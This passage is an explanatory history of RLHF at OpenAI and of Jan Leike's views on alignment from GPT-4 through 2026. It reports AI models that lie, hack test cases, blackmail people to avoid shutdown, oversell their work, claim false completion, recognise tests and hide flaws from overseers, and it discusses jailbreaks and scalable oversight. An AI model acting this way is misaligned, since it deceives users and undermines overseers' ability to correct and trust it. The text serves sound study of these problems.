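This partly gets around the difficulty OpenAI had described with ChatGPT, that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. For a summary, the source text can serve as one. But the method is limited by how well GPT-4 can spot its own mistakes. Jakub Pachocki, another OpenAI researcher, told Kahn that the model's greater size and larger training data also seemed to have made it more accurate. The launch page describes the RLHF process as the same one OpenAI had used for GPT-3.5. If so, part of the gain came from applying it to a better base model, and it makes little sense to credit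 the whole improvement to either RLHF or the base model.

RLHF made GPT-4's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The GPT-4 base model came close to this on a sample of multiple-choice questions, but the finished model did not. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated when asked to state its confidence in words than when researchers read the probabilities from the model. So the model kept some information about its own reliability after the training.

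Other models had the same problem. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which draws on more than 650 experiments, found that ordinary pretraining produces good calibration, even in small models, and that later training can break it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to incentives. Most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, so a model does better by guessing.

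Jailbreaks also still worked, although OpenAI had made the model more robust by paying people to try to get around the safeguards and training it on the results. The easiest way to jailbreak it was through the system message, a new feature that let developers set the chatbot's style and task. OpenAI also warned that a model's underlying ability to produce harmful content remains "latent" after fine-tuning. On this view, RLHF had taught GPT-4 when not to use some of its abilities but had not removed them.

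### How OpenAI credits the work

The ChatGPT launch post had only a list of names, but the GPT-4 report ends with several pages of credits that give many people a role. Leike and Lowe each appear as "Alignment co-lead" in the section on reinforcement learning and alignment. That section names 23 core contributors, and several others have leading roles:

| Person | Role in the credits |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | Overall lead |
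| Barret Zoph | Overall training lead |
| Shengjia Zhao | Reward model lead |
| Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang | Refusals and model safety co-leads |
| Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe | Alignment co-leads |

Leike is also listed under dataset contributions, model safety, refusals, foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work, and the content of the blog post and paper. He is not listed under the flagship training runs, the system card, safety and policy evaluations, or any part of deployment. Lowe is listed everywhere Leike is, and also under the system card, safety and policy evaluations, and OpenAI's internal adversarial testers. This suggests that Lowe worked on more of the practical safety work for GPT-4, though the lists do not show how much either of them did.

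OpenAI sorts all the lists alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who contributed most. It credits individuals rather than teams, and doesn't attribute the rule-based reward models or any other technique to the alignment team. Judging by the titles, Heidecke and Zhang most likely led the work on refusals. Zhang was an InstructGPT author, and seven of the 14 people on the refusals list are also on the list for foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work. So people who had developed the earlier method were helping to extend it, but the credits don't show which team they were on by then.

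The lists are also incomplete as a history. The one for foundational work omits Schulman, who invented PPO and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Paul Christiano, who had left the company. Leike's absence from the list for flagship training runs is reasonable evidence that he did not run the final training, but not that he had no say in how it went.

OpenAI also cites Leike's work on the method. For RLHF in general, it cites the 2017 paper he co-wrote, in one place as the only source. For its "model-assisted safety pipeline", which included the rule-based reward models, it cites a 2022 post on alignment strategy by Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu. The post makes Leike one of the people who set out the general approach of using AI to help align AI, but it doesn't establish that he designed the rule-based reward models. Heidecke and Schulman co-wrote the 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, but Leike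 and Lowe did not. This is weak evidence about who did the work in 2023, since the paper appeared after Leike had left OpenAI.

A biography of Leike published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, makes a similar distinction. It describes him as involved in "the development of InstructGPT, ChatGPT, and the alignment of GPT-4", which credits him with a part in GPT-4's alignment but not in building the model as a whole.

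## What Leike said about how aligned the models were

Within a month of GPT-4's release, Leike publicly urged caution. As companies scrambled to build language models into every part of the economy, he asked in a post that Willison (2023) quoted, "can we pause and think whether it is wise to do so?" He called the technology immature, wrote that "we don't understand how it works", and warned of "a lot of correlated failures". Failures are correlated when they share a cause. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one flaw in it can harm them all at once.

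Earlier that year he had told Heaven that ChatGPT was more aligned with what people want than the models before it. Both statements can be true, since a model can be much better than GPT-3 and still too unreliable to run an economy on.

He said much more that summer, after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which he led with Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Leike discussed the plan with Daniel Filan in July 2023, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. In August he discussed it with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

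Leike told Wiblin that ChatGPT and its base model were "actually quite different", and that the difference showed there was something real about the alignment problem. He said RLHF worked well for the time being because people could "for the most part" tell whether an answer was good, since ChatGPT's tasks weren't very complex.

But nobody could explain what the training had taught the models. Nearly all of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet it followed instructions in German, though it sometimes answered them in English. Fairly simple jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4, and Leike concluded that it had not learned the general lesson that it shouldn't do bad things. Wiblin suggested that it might have learned something more like "don't help people commit crimes, unless you're in a play". Leike said "we know almost nothing" about what the reward model behind ChatGPT based its scores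 on.

### Why he thought RLHF would not scale

"We fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale," Leike told Wiblin. He told Filan that it "just won't scale", because it depends on people understanding the system's work in detail. The people who judge AI systems don't keep improving as the systems do.

The contractors who trained InstructGPT mostly compared answers they could read in a few minutes. Leike gave a complicated codebase and a textbook as examples of harder work. Suppose a labeler has an afternoon to compare two versions of a large payment program. One crashes when a customer enters a foreign address. The other runs smoothly but has a security hole that exposes card numbers. The labeler finds the crash, misses the hole and prefers the second program. Training on that choice makes the model more likely to write programs like the second one.

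More labelers would not solve this, because they all tend to catch the obvious bugs and miss the subtle ones, so their mistakes don't cancel out. A model trained on their judgements could learn "I shouldn't make the kind of mistakes humans would find", Leike said, when it should learn to avoid every mistake it recognizes. Both rules fit the training data equally well. In the worst case, a capable model could learn from the feedback exactly which bugs people miss, and use bugs of that kind to hide malicious code.

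OpenAI had already run into a mild form of the problem when ChatGPT's trainers could not tell true answers from false ones. Leike expected it to become much worse once AI did research. He told Filan that a system might do as much work as millions of people, far more than anyone could check. Even reading a single paper carefully might not be enough, since fake research by human scientists has sometimes gone undetected for decades.

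How a model would respond to flawed feedback was an open question. Wiblin described a model whose trainers catch it lying nine times out of ten and accidentally reward it the tenth time. Some people expect such a model to develop a general aversion to lying, as most humans do, while others expect it to become a skilled liar. Leike answered that "we don't know, and I think we should know". He wanted to find out by experiment, for instance by training models to lie and studying how they behaved.

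He also separated this research from work on OpenAI's products. He said that fixing jailbreaks and detecting abuse had to continue, but as part of the work on ChatGPT. The Superalignment team would take on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". GPT-4 could not write a whole complicated codebase, and it wasn't clever enough to hide malicious code from people, but later models might be. The team therefore needed a way to tell whether a model truly wants to help or only pretends to while people are watching.

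### Using AI to check AI

Leike proposed replacing plain RLHF with scalable oversight. In the simplest version, a second model writes a critique of the first model's work. Checking a bug that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding one in a long program. People can therefore train the critic with ordinary RLHF, then use its critiques to judge work they could not judge alone. The method relies on Leike's view that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, which he thought was also true of alignment research.

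A critic might fail to mention problems it could detect. To measure this, Leike suggested taking a good piece of work and making a copy with a subtle flaw. Researchers train one model to tell the two versions apart, and have another, built on the same base model, write a critique. Suppose the first model identifies the flawed version 90% of the time, but the critiques mention the flaw only 60% of the time (both figures are invented). The 30-point gap suggests that the model often has information about a flaw that its critiques leave out. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring, because if a model had planted malicious code, another copy of it would probably point the code out.

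Filan objected that RLHF might reward answers that merely sound good, and that people could make the same mistake with critiques. They might train a critic whose objections sound convincing, then use it to train another that is even better at sounding convincing. Leike called this a "really important, valid concern" and one of the main things his team had to resolve. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the oversight caught it.

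This is a reasonable test, but a model that researchers have made deceptive may be easier to catch than one that became deceptive without anyone intending it. AI assistance can extend a judge's expertise, but the judge needs some to begin with. Leike also mentioned preliminary experiments in which people who couldn't code had used AI assistance to look for problems in code, and he said they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions".

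### InstructGPT as a reason for optimism

Despite all this, Leike told Wiblin that the plan was "pretty likely going to work". He had written about his optimism in a 2022 post, which Longterm Wiki summarizes as arguing that current research was making meaningful progress. InstructGPT was part of his case. If researchers had failed to align even the language models of the day, he would have been more pessimistic about aligning more powerful ones, but they had succeeded, so he saw reason for hope.

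The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much hope the result justifies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people can solve alignment for superhuman AI. They also think that InstructGPT had a 95% chance of working if the larger problem is solvable, and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the models of 2022 were easy to supervise either way. (All these figures are invented.) After learning that InstructGPT worked, they should put the chance that the larger problem is solvable at

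$$
\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54
$$

If InstructGPT had failed, the same calculation would give 0.20, so failure would have been very bad news. Its success is only mildly good news because it was likely in any case.

So the strength of the argument depends on how surprising InstructGPT's success was. Leike told Wiblin it was "wild to me how well it actually worked", especially that people preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But he also found the result obvious in hindsight, saying that if you train a model on human preferences, "of course, it's going to be better for human preferences". That makes it weaker evidence about harder problems. InstructGPT also succeeded at tasks that people could judge, and Leike's own argument against RLHF was that people would not always be able to do so. His optimism about superhuman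 AI therefore had to rest mainly on the new plan.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's commitment of money and computing power but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. He did not see how it "makes the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder".

Filan raised a more specific version of this worry with Leike. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then have it work out how to align superintelligence. Such a system would need to be smart, creative, good at planning and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong. Those abilities might make the system itself dangerous. Filan also wondered what would be left for it to solve if researchers could already align a system like that.

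Leike admitted that he didn't know how to align an AI vastly smarter than people, and he didn't think anyone else did. But he said people only had to align the next model, which would help align the one after it, and so on. The early systems would not need long-term goals, because researchers could give them small tasks, such as suggesting follow-up experiments for a paper. Researchers could also measure how good a model was at dangerous things, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how useful it was for research.

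Filan pointed out that small tasks seemed at odds with automating 99.9% of alignment research, since choosing the next experiment requires some idea of the overall goal. Leike replied that the goal could go into the prompt. Training would reward the model for suggestions that looked good to a person, without waiting years to see how the project turned out. He accepted that this might make the system less capable, but he didn't think this "alignment tax" mattered much for a research assistant, which only has to be useful to the people who built it. It would be a serious handicap for a chatbot competing with other companies' chatbots.

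This reply deals fairly well with the danger of training a model to pursue long-term goals. It is less convincing on supervision, because a person still has to decide whether a research suggestion looks good. Leike himself gave research as an example of work that people judge badly. The plan also requires each model to be aligned well enough to help with the next, so an unnoticed early mistake could spread to every later model.

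### From GPT-4o to his 2026 reassessment

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, accusing it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as TIME reported, and joined its rival Anthropic to work on alignment. The following year OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a later ChatGPT model, because it flattered users too much. Users could understand the answers, but training on their approval had gone wrong because what pleased them was not always good for them. This was different from the problem Leike had emphasized. On the newsletter jasmi.news, the "sycophancy saga" prompted the observation that people often mean different things by alignment. A flattering model may do what a user wants at that moment without helping them.

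By then companies were using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, and Leike was getting nervous. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases", meaning it found ways to make its code pass tests without doing the job properly. Most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Early in 2025 he wrote an internal memo about his concerns, but he now thinks it "didn't age well".

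His post is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", and his main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI system puts the model under test in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

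Simple fixes had worked surprisingly well against the blackmail and similar behaviour. Anthropic added some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for the reward model. Leike writes that the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

A model might also do well on such tests because it recognizes them as tests. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognize tests. The finished model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, so he thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the progress. He calls auditing "very imperfect" but the best measure available.

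His view of the harder problem had changed less. In January 2026 he wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once they could not, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that they could neither look at nor fully trust. He had made the same objection to RLHF in 2023, and he describes the problem as still unsolved. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to extend scalable oversight to hard tasks without clear right answers, but made little progress.

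The automated researcher now seemed closer. Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of the reading of records of models' behaviour. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike thought people would still be able to follow the work of an AI researcher at about human level, since alignment is their own field. He said he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

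In an excerpt that Scene Wiki reproduces, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Leike's post does better than some of Anthropic's other recent writing at weighing the reassuring evidence about models less capable than people against the fact that nobody yet knows what happens beyond that point. He is nervous that the company seems to be moving away from concerns about AI that systematically seeks power, and towards treating the danger as something like an industrial accident.

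A footnote in Leike's post is a reason to be cautious about the reassuring evidence. He wrote that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. If a little training can make a model much better and a little more can make it much worse, its good behaviour may be superficial. But this shows only that someone could deliberately undo the training. It doesn't show whether good behaviour would survive a large increase in ability, and tests on current models can't settle that.

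A commenter on the post raised a different concern, similar to Leike's 2023 warning about correlated failures. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If copies of one model do most alignment research, they may all make the same subtle errors of judgement, with no independent group to notice. Leike suggested having models repeat the most interesting experiments many times, which would catch flukes but not a mistake that every copy makes.

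Others dispute how well aligned current models are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. According to the post, this happens mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check automatically. Leike had expected human feedback to fail on tasks like these, so the problem he predicted may already have begun to appear.

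Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger (2025) is more positive about current models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considers most of them "pretty well aligned", and if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.
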